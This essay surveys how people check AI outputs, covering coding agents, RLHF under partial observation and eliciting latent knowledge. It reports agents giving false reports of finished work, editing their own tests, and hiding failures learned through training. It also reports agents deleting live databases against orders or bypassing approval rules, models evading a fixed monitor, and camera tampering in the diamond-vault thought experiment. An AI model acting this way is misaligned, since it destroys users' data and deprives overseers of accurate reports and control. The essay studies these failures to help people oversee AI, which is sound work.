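A reviewer may find an AI's answer convincing even when it rests on misleading documents. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that models given such documents tended to express wrong answers with more confidence, and that their explanations sometimes closely echoed the documents. When that happens, the answer, the explanation and the source all agree, much as the speed, altitude and temperature on an A330's displays can agree when one iced probe has corrupted all three.

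The features that persuade the AI may also persuade the reviewer. The systems that Zhu and colleagues tested adopted the false conclusion in 61% of cases when the documents looked like research papers, and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The fact-checking participants also judged documents by format and statistics. A false document that looks like a scientific paper could therefore mislead both the AI and a reviewer who reads it carefully.

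A second AI can fail in the same way if it searches the same material. Zhu and colleagues had another agent check each report claim by claim, using a search pool that still contained the false documents. In the setup they tested, this check reduced adoption of the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The same models had classed all of those documents as misleading when asked to verify them individually with a search tool. This is partly because the researchers had kept only documents on which all their checking models agreed. Still, the models could recognise the falsehoods in a focused check but often accepted them during a long research task.

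Automated systems can even treat sound evidence as faulty. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI systems that found both a genuine dataset and a fabricated one sometimes questioned the genuine dataset's methods and accepted the fabricated one. Similarly, the computers on XL Airways 888T rejected the only working angle-of-attack sensor.

Expert reviewers can check an AI answer against their own knowledge, which the AI did not select. Headache specialists who assessed literature summaries for *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) stressed that a summary should not repeat wrong information from its source. A reviewer who only compared the summary with its source would miss such an error.

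### Searching afresh

Anyone can check an AI answer against other sources, but many people don't, or don't benefit when they do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could look elsewhere for answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still relied on wrong answers. Some always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the particular answer.

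People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. However, the researchers had written the chatbot's wrong answers themselves, so another system was not especially likely to repeat them. The result may therefore overstate how well a second AI works as a check in ordinary use, where two systems may make the same error because they read the same page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that research agents' searches often converge on a very small part of the web.

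AI may also have written some of the pages a search finds. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detection tool on pages cited by AI search engines and classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, but it may repeat an error from another AI answer.

Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted several sources, and one asked for "three different places, three different sources". That helps only if the sources got their information separately. Ten websites that copied one mistaken press release add no evidence to it, so a reviewer needs to trace a claim to its original source. It also helps to search for the original question rather than the AI's answer, because searching for the answer favours pages that repeat it.

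## Checking a coding agent through its own tests and reports

When an AI agent changes a program or a database, the user can rarely check the result by searching, as they could with an answer to a question, because nobody has published the right result. They have to examine the work itself, and most of what they see of it comes from the agent.

An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research organisation Data & Society, describe a language model that turns the goal into a plan and a second layer that acts on it by running code, editing files or using websites. Each action returns a tool output, such as an error message or a list of files, which the model uses to choose its next step. The user can usually see some of the following:

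| What the user sees | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent writes it | The agent may not follow it |
| Log of actions | Software records the actions; the agent often writes the commentary | The commentary can be wrong, and the log can be very long |
| Test results | Software runs the tests, but the agent may have written or changed them | The tests may miss the error |
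| Request for approval | The agent chooses the action and often describes it | The description may leave out a consequence |
| Final report | The agent writes it | It may describe work the agent did not do |
| Changed files | They are the work itself | There may be too much to read |

Developers often rely on a coding agent's plan and test results, which saves them a lot of reading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did, and passing tests as proof that the code is correct. But *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that agents may modify their own tests. A failing test can then pass without any improvement in the code.

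An accurate tool output can also mislead both the agent and the user. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent wrote code to carry out tasks in business management software. The software returned an error when the agent used a wrong field name, but not when the code ran and broke a company policy. After such violations, the agent almost always reported success. In one case, it had invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge. The researchers found the wrong outcomes only by running a separate program to check them. A user who read "no errors" in the log would have had the same evidence as the agent.

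Logs can still reveal errors that a check of the result misses. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare the speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its figures fell within the accepted range, and the team thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that the fly's speed happened to be close to the average. Such a review can take a lot of work. In another case Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

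### Silent defects in 71 programming tasks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's code when the visible checks pass. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that failed the checks in two, and code with a silent defect, an error that no visible check catches, in the other two. The researchers supplied the checks and warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

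One participant did not engage with the last task, which left 71 tasks with silent defects. In 65 of them, participants checked more than the required minimum. In 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed 28 defects, two of them without a targeted check.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example | 23 |
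| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

Participants had produced evidence of the defect in only nine of the 43 failures. In most of the others, they had checked something, but their checks would have given the same result whether the code was right or wrong.

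The billing task shows how this happens. The program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective code ignored refunds too. If *A* is the total of approved charges and *R* the total of refunds, the correct balance is *A* − *R*, but the code returned *A*. The two differ by *R*, so a test without a refund cannot reveal the error. With invented amounts:

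| Test | Correct balance | Defective code |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of $40 and $25 | $65 | $65 |
| The same, plus a cancelled charge of $15 | $65 | $65 |
| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

If the supplied example contains no refund, rerunning it can't show whether refunds work. Testing the cancelled charge is sensible, but it wouldn't expose the defect either. The last test takes perhaps a minute and exposes the defect at once, provided the person works out the expected balance from the requirements. Some participants asked the agent to write tests or handle unusual cases, which can help, but an agent that has misread the refund rule may write a test that expects $50.

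Participants seldom seemed to know when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, and only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, but average confidence was similar, at 4.50 for billing and 4.08 for the timetable.

These programmers had more information than the crew of Aeroperú 603, because the defective code was on the screen beside the requirements. A good enough programmer could have found the error by reading. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Much of the failure therefore depended on skill and attention, and the passing checks contributed by giving people a reason to stop looking.

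Participants seemed to look harder after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Just six people saw the tasks in the second order, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The study's overall rates may not apply to professional work. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and one participant said the stakes seemed too low to justify more effort. On the other hand, participants learned their results halfway through, while developers rarely find out so quickly about errors they have missed. After seeing their results, some participants suspected a trap, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second.

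### Reports that did not match the work

An agent's written report can also be wrong about what the agent did. Hinshelwood (2026), in *AI Agents Lie About Being Done*, describes an agent that reported every task complete when half the tests were missing. Evdokimova (2026), in *“Commit created” — but it isn’t*, discusses an agent that reported creating a commit (a saved set of changes to a project) that did not exist. Such a report can name the files and even quote an identification code for the commit. These details make the report more convincing, but they also come from the agent. A developer can check by looking for the commit in the project's history.

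Software can misreport its own results in the same way. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t* (Leth, 2026), an article about the coding agent Claude Code, describes a website feature that notifies search engines of changed pages. The feature reported how many pages it had submitted, but it was counting attempts, and the search service was rejecting all of them. Leth discovered this only while looking into something else. Two other features released in the same quarter also reported success without verifying it.

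It is hard to say how common false reports are. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and found that problems became less frequent overall. Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those problems, but that does not necessarily mean they became more frequent. The researchers identified problems from developers' objections, so they could not count false reports that nobody noticed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 339 false or unsupported claims, including misreported observations and overstated success. It has a similar limit because it started from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the error.

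*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing agents' reports with records of their actions. Agents reviewing sets of files left some unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Nobody had told the agents to hide anything, and the record of their actions was in their context. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often.

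Results on small jobs are more reassuring. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small programming projects in which a shortcut could make the job look finished, then compared the agents' changes with their reports. Most of the 14 combinations of model and software had no runs, out of 12, in which the agent took the shortcut and reported the job as done. An agent that did this one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of 12 clean runs, but clean results from most of the 14 combinations suggest that the behaviour is rare on such tasks.

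An agent's report on open-ended research is harder to check than a claim about a commit, because no single record shows whether the research is good. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes a small study of research agents, acknowledges that evaluators have a lot of freedom in interpreting the results of such evaluations.

Users do not always check the real state of a system, even when it is in front of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser view in the same program showed only two.

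### What users could know, see, stop and undo

More serious failures appear in public databases of AI incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two of these databases into 12 kinds of failure. They argue that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up, not only on how capable its model is.

The software company PocketOS apparently lacked all four abilities. Its coding agent was doing a routine task with an access key meant for managing internet domains, but the key also gave it power over the company's live data. The agent deleted the main database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. Nobody had time to see what was happening and stop it, and without those backups the company could not easily undo the deletion.

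In 152 of the incidents, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. Lovable, a service that builds applications with AI, produced code that was supposed to control who could see users' data but instead blocked authorized people and admitted everyone else. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the error, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. Someone could have found the error by trying to open the data from an account without permission, much as a refund test exposes the billing defect.

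These counts cover only the incidents that journalists and others have recorded, so they don't measure how often agents fail. They also leave out defects that nobody has found yet. Wang and colleagues also include simple chatbots, and in 453 of the 695 incidents a person was involved in each step the system took.

A common safeguard is to make the agent ask permission before it does anything risky. Wang and colleagues note that this can fail if the agent skips the request, the designers don't require one for the action that matters, or people approve without reading. At Amazon, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Without a second person's review, it then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

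### Checking without redoing the work

Direct checking takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use an agent. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer who reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour (an invented rate), 300 lines take 45 minutes and 15,000 take nearly 38 hours. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action. Dissanayake and colleagues write that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation". In their study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

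*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 developers experienced with coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at important milestones.

One response is to make the agent's work easier to review. Passi and Singh propose letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a related idea with another 12 people, using a new screen that listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unmet or unknown, and linked each one to the relevant part of the log. People who spotted an error did so in about 230 seconds, down from 271. But overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, and when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete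 got a green tick. In the experiments on retrieved evidence, AI-written explanations also made people too trusting.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests matching the evidence users see to the task. Someone who asks for a web page should see the page, which is sound advice because the page is the work itself. For a program that processes data, the paper suggests a written summary of steps such as how the program handles missing values. The summary is quicker to read than code, but if the agent writes it, it is another report to check.

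*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions. This seems most worth the effort for catching false claims about commits or completed tests, because software can do much of the comparison. It would not catch the billing defect, since the log would correctly show that the tests had passed. The paper's proposal that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's is more useful for that defect. A programmer could write down the right balance for a charge and a refund before opening the agent's tests.

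Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to schedule breaks for reviewers, because people who approve one request after another stop reading them. They want the reviewer to be someone who does not benefit from approving the work. They argue that better explanations and logs will not be enough, because users rarely study every detail and explanations can be wrong. Passi and Singh add that organisations must give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise a reviewer may be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

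When an agent acts as fast as it did at PocketOS, reviewing its actions afterwards is not enough. Wang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the agent can do and whether someone can reverse its actions. They regard an instruction in the agent's prompt as only a request. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. An access key that cannot delete data would prevent such a deletion without anyone having to watch the agent.

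Researchers have not yet shown how much most of these measures would help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations find out by planting known errors in an agent's work and seeing whether reviewers catch them. The choice of errors matters, just as it mattered that Boeing tested pilots' responses to unwanted trim without the false alarms that would accompany it. A team that planted only errors that make a test fail would overestimate its reviewers, because participants in the programming study readily found such errors but left 61% of the silent defects in place.

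## What training does when the human judges from a partial view

An iced pitot probe gives the same false reading whether or not the pilot believes it. Training on human approval, however, changes an AI model by strengthening whatever behavior reviewers approved. If reviewers regularly miss one kind of error, the model can come to make that error more often.

An awkward camera angle can be enough to cause this. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recount a 2017 case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so people approved, and their approval rewarded the wrong movement.

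### True value and apparent value

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare two pieces of a model's work and choose the better one. The training system uses many such choices to estimate how much people value each result, then adjusts the model to score higher on that estimate. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what happens when people see only part of what the model did.

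Let *s* be the full sequence of states during a task, such as what each command did to the computer. The reviewer sees only an observation, *O*(*s*), for instance a log. Different sequences can produce the same log, so the reviewer has a belief *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)), the probability they give to each possible sequence *s*′ after reading it. The true return *G*(*s*) is the value of what really happened, by the reviewer's own standards. The apparent return averages the true returns over everything the reviewer thinks may have happened:

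*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) · *G*(*s*′)

The reviewer chooses the first of two pieces of work with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is its apparent return minus the second's and *β* measures how consistently the reviewer chooses the better-looking one. Standard RLHF assumes the reviewer saw everything, so given enough comparisons it learns the apparent return *G*_obs (up to a constant) instead of the true return *G*, and trains the model to maximise *G*_obs.

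The reviewer can be wrong in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*)

underestimation error = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs)

Take a model that has to install a program, with success worth +1 to the user and failure −1. The installer prints an error message if it fails and nothing if it succeeds, but the model can suppress the message. The reviewer thinks an empty log means success with probability 0.9, so an empty log looks worth

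0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

When a failure is hidden, the log is empty and the reviewer values the result at 0.8 instead of its true −1, an overestimate of 1.8. Because the reviewer judges visible failures accurately, training favours hiding them, even though the user has the same broken installation either way.

The empty log also undersells a real success, which looks worth 0.8 instead of 1. The model could remove the doubt by printing a long log, at a cost to the user of, say, 0.1 in reading time:

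| What the model does | True return | Apparent return | Reviewer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, empty log | 1 | 0.8 | Underestimates by 0.2 |
| Succeeds, long log | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| Fails, error visible | −1 | −1 | None |
| Fails, error hidden | −1 | 0.8 | Overestimates by 1.8 |

The long log now beats the empty one in training, although the user would be better off without it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

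Lang and colleagues name both effects. They compare policies, meaning rules for how the model acts, by their average results. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it looks better to the reviewer and the reviewer overestimates it more. It shows overjustification relative to another if the reviewer underestimates it less but its true results are worse. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

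Their main theorem compares the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. If the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and the truly best one does not look optimal, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy, on average,

apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so the difference between its apparent and true return is larger. Since that difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the best-looking policy must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation than the truly best one.

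More suspicious reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem. If the reviewer thinks an empty log means success with probability *q*, they give it an expected score of 2*q* − 1, which is higher than the −1 for a visible failure unless *q* is zero. It helps if reviewers dislike concealment itself. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a model installs a graphics driver and then may try to install a second package. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further *r*. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the reviewer suspects a hidden failure with some probability and otherwise assumes the model didn't try. Training favours hiding errors as long as that probability is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is one half when *r* = 5. In simulations, the trained model's behaviour switched at this threshold.

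Above that threshold, suspicion can itself cause harm. Sometimes the second installation is so unlikely to work that the model should stop after the first. But if it stops, the log shows nothing about the second installation, just as it would if the model had hidden a failure. The model therefore learns to attempt the installation anyway and display the error.

### Correcting for what the reviewer believes

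A training system with information about what reviewers believed could interpret their feedback better. In the robot-hand case, it would treat the approval as approval of grasping the ball, which is what people thought they saw.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with an artificial reviewer whose beliefs the training system knew. Standard training missed the best policy in all four. Corrected training found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

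Luck came into it because feedback can be ambiguous even when the system knows the reviewer's beliefs exactly. In the installation example, let *a* be the value of success and *b* the value of a hidden failure. Feedback on empty logs reveals only that

0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.8

The true values, 1 and −1, fit this equation, but so do 0.5 and 3.5. A model trained on the second pair would try to fail and hide it. Ruling that out requires another assumption, for example that a hidden failure is at least as bad as a visible one.

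People also don't have a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré suppose that they think in features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and value a result by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. They prove that, under this assumption, feedback determines people's values if the observations lead people to believe in varied enough combinations of features. Since nobody can list a reviewer's features exactly, they suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to build a description broad enough to include those features. No experiment has tested this proposal yet.

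### How well the theory fits present systems

The theorem describes the policy that looks best to the human judge, learned from unlimited comparisons. Real training falls well short of that, so the theorem shows which way training pushes a model but is little help in estimating how often a particular product deceives its users.

It also holds the reviewer's beliefs fixed, but people learn. If half of all installations fail and users find out, they will stop treating an empty log as 90% likely to mean success. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew the model's policy would judge its average return correctly. But a reviewer who has learned that half the empty logs hide failures still values an empty log at 0, above the −1 for a visible error. If the reviewer keeps comparing logs one pair at a time, training still rewards hiding errors.

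The theory is too optimistic in another respect. It assumes that what the reviewer sees depends only on the state of the world, and leaves out anything the model says about its own work. Current coding agents write much of what their users read, including reports of work they have not done.

The approval need not come from a person, since the same reasoning applies to any evaluator that checks only the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small language models to answer questions by searching. The models could also use a forbidden source of correct answers, and the training reward did not depend on how they got the answer. The researchers then tried adding a monitor, a second model that read the full record and penalised misconduct:

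| Model | Use of the forbidden source before training | After training on results | With a fixed monitor added | With a monitor that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that rewarding results alone can teach a model to break a rule, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to lie. After this training, the models passed off the forbidden answer as an ordinary search result only 5% to 15% of the time. In a separate role-playing task, where models could conceal their mistakes or motives, the same kind of training cut the largest model's deception rate from 69% to 31%.

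The fixed monitor often failed because the models found wording that got past it, and training then reinforced that wording. The learning monitor earned a reward only when a simple text search found its quoted evidence in the record and a third model, the verifier, then confirmed its accusation. Without the text search, the verifier accepted about half of the unfounded accusations, and the supervised model used the forbidden source almost every time. A monitor smaller than the model it supervised worked about as well as one of equal size.

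All of this relied on a complete and accurate record. The hardest case is when the model can also change what the record shows.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's many locks and machines. For each possible plan, it predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them.

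Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might protect the diamond, while another lets a thief take it and puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The predicted footage is the same for both plans, so people rate them equally. Putting up a picture may also be easier than stopping the thief.

However, the system apparently could not predict the footage correctly without also predicting that someone would tamper with the camera. The authors imagine training an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer the owner's questions, such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on easy cases in which they were sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer honestly in hard ones.

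Two different reporters would pass that training. The "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. They agree whenever people judge correctly, so they score equally well on those cases. If people make mistakes in training, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes. When the camera is showing a fake, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The owner would only hear their own mistake repeated, much as the crew of Aeroperú 603 heard their own plane's faulty altitude data from their controller.

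### Why more cameras may not be enough

Installing more sensors often works in aviation if the new ones measure in a different way. Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors seem a good idea, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and they think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own AI.

Other researchers suggested cleverer versions. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each could fail (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge):

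| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Keep some sensors secret from the AI and show them to the people who label the training answers | The AI works out that the sensors exist, and the reporter learns what people would conclude from all of them |
| Have the AI predict the readings of sensors that nobody has installed | It has never had to predict a non-existent sensor, or it correctly predicts that it would have tampered with that one too |
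| Run a new experiment afterwards, such as an X-ray of the room | The tampering also affects the new instruments, or an experiment the AI designed creates false evidence |
| Look for plans that resemble obvious tampering | A small change to the hidden plan makes it fail altogether, so no obvious version exists to compare it with |

The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are. Guarding against every possible failure is a reasonable standard for a method meant to work however capable AI becomes, but a poor guide to which checks to install today. Current agents can be careless or take forbidden shortcuts without being able to defeat every instrument around them. A log they cannot write to or a sensor they cannot access is still a strong check on them.

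The vault also differs from most current products in having one part that predicts footage and another that searches for plans. A coding agent, for example, is usually a language model that chooses its next action directly. The reporter's problem applies to current products more readily than the vault itself does, because people also train language models to answer questions that the people themselves sometimes get wrong.

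### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated thousands of short programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Each program then measures how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has changed the vault's code so that the other two measurements always indicate a diamond. All three measurements therefore indicate that the diamond is still there after the robber has taken it.

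A detector is trained on simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and on harder ones, in which some measurements are false but not marked as such. It must then tell real diamonds from faked ones when every measurement is positive. Across this and three other datasets, the researchers' methods beat simple alternatives in most cases but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves, so the test does not show how a detector would cope with a system learning to evade it.

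One approach is to look at how a prediction arises inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the goal of telling whether a model predicts a diamond on camera because it expects the diamond to stay there or because it expects tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested simple detectors of unusual internal activity on models trained to behave abnormally in some situations. The detectors sometimes worked very well, especially on arithmetic, but results varied greatly between models and tasks.

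A false measurement may also lack the effects of a real change, because an error changes only the reading itself, while a real change can also alter whatever depends on the measured quantity. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) builds a general method on this difference. The motionless altimeter on West Air Sweden 294 was a clue of this kind. The method is for faults in general, though, and someone tampering deliberately could alter the dependent readings too.

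### Asking the model what it knows

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter, and its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One prize-winning idea was to penalise answers that change abruptly. In one example, a diamond thief slides a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft every time until the last attempt, then suddenly says the diamond is safe, while an honest reporter's answer hardly changes. The idea could fail if the system stores its knowledge in something like sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning. ARC found a possible counterexample to every family of proposals it described.

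Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their result covers training that rewards a system's answers and treats systems that score equally well the same. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that a system can learn, then any system that always maximises its reward will say what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, the training may still produce such a system. For example, an engineer might label every program in training correctly, and the model could still learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code works. The two predictions would differ only on bugs the engineer would miss.

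The second result rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest system, but training might still do so nearly every time. The proof doesn't establish how often training would succeed. It also doesn't cover methods that use what happens inside the model to choose between systems that give the same answers.

Several recent studies try to uncover knowledge that a model does not reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Many of their techniques helped an AI auditor guess the secret. The best ones wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the auditor's guesses because they had planted the secrets themselves, whereas the vault's owner had no way to check.

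*Telling FIBS* (2026) instead trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on a large set of statements that are plainly true or false in context. It reports that these probes can detect sabotage, including deception that the model never puts into words. Although a probe does not depend on the model's willingness to answer, its training depends on falsehoods that people can label. Whether it still works on falsehoods that people cannot recognise is much the same question that Christiano and colleagues raised about the reporter.

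*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators who range from poor to good, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to act as if its evaluator were ideal. No ideal evaluator is available for training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might act as it would for an evaluator who is merely harder to fool.

All these methods assume that the model has the knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that forecasts the camera footage accurately but cannot distinguish a real scene from a faked one. ARC calls this situation extremely weird, but if it occurred, even an honest reporter could not say whether the diamond was there.
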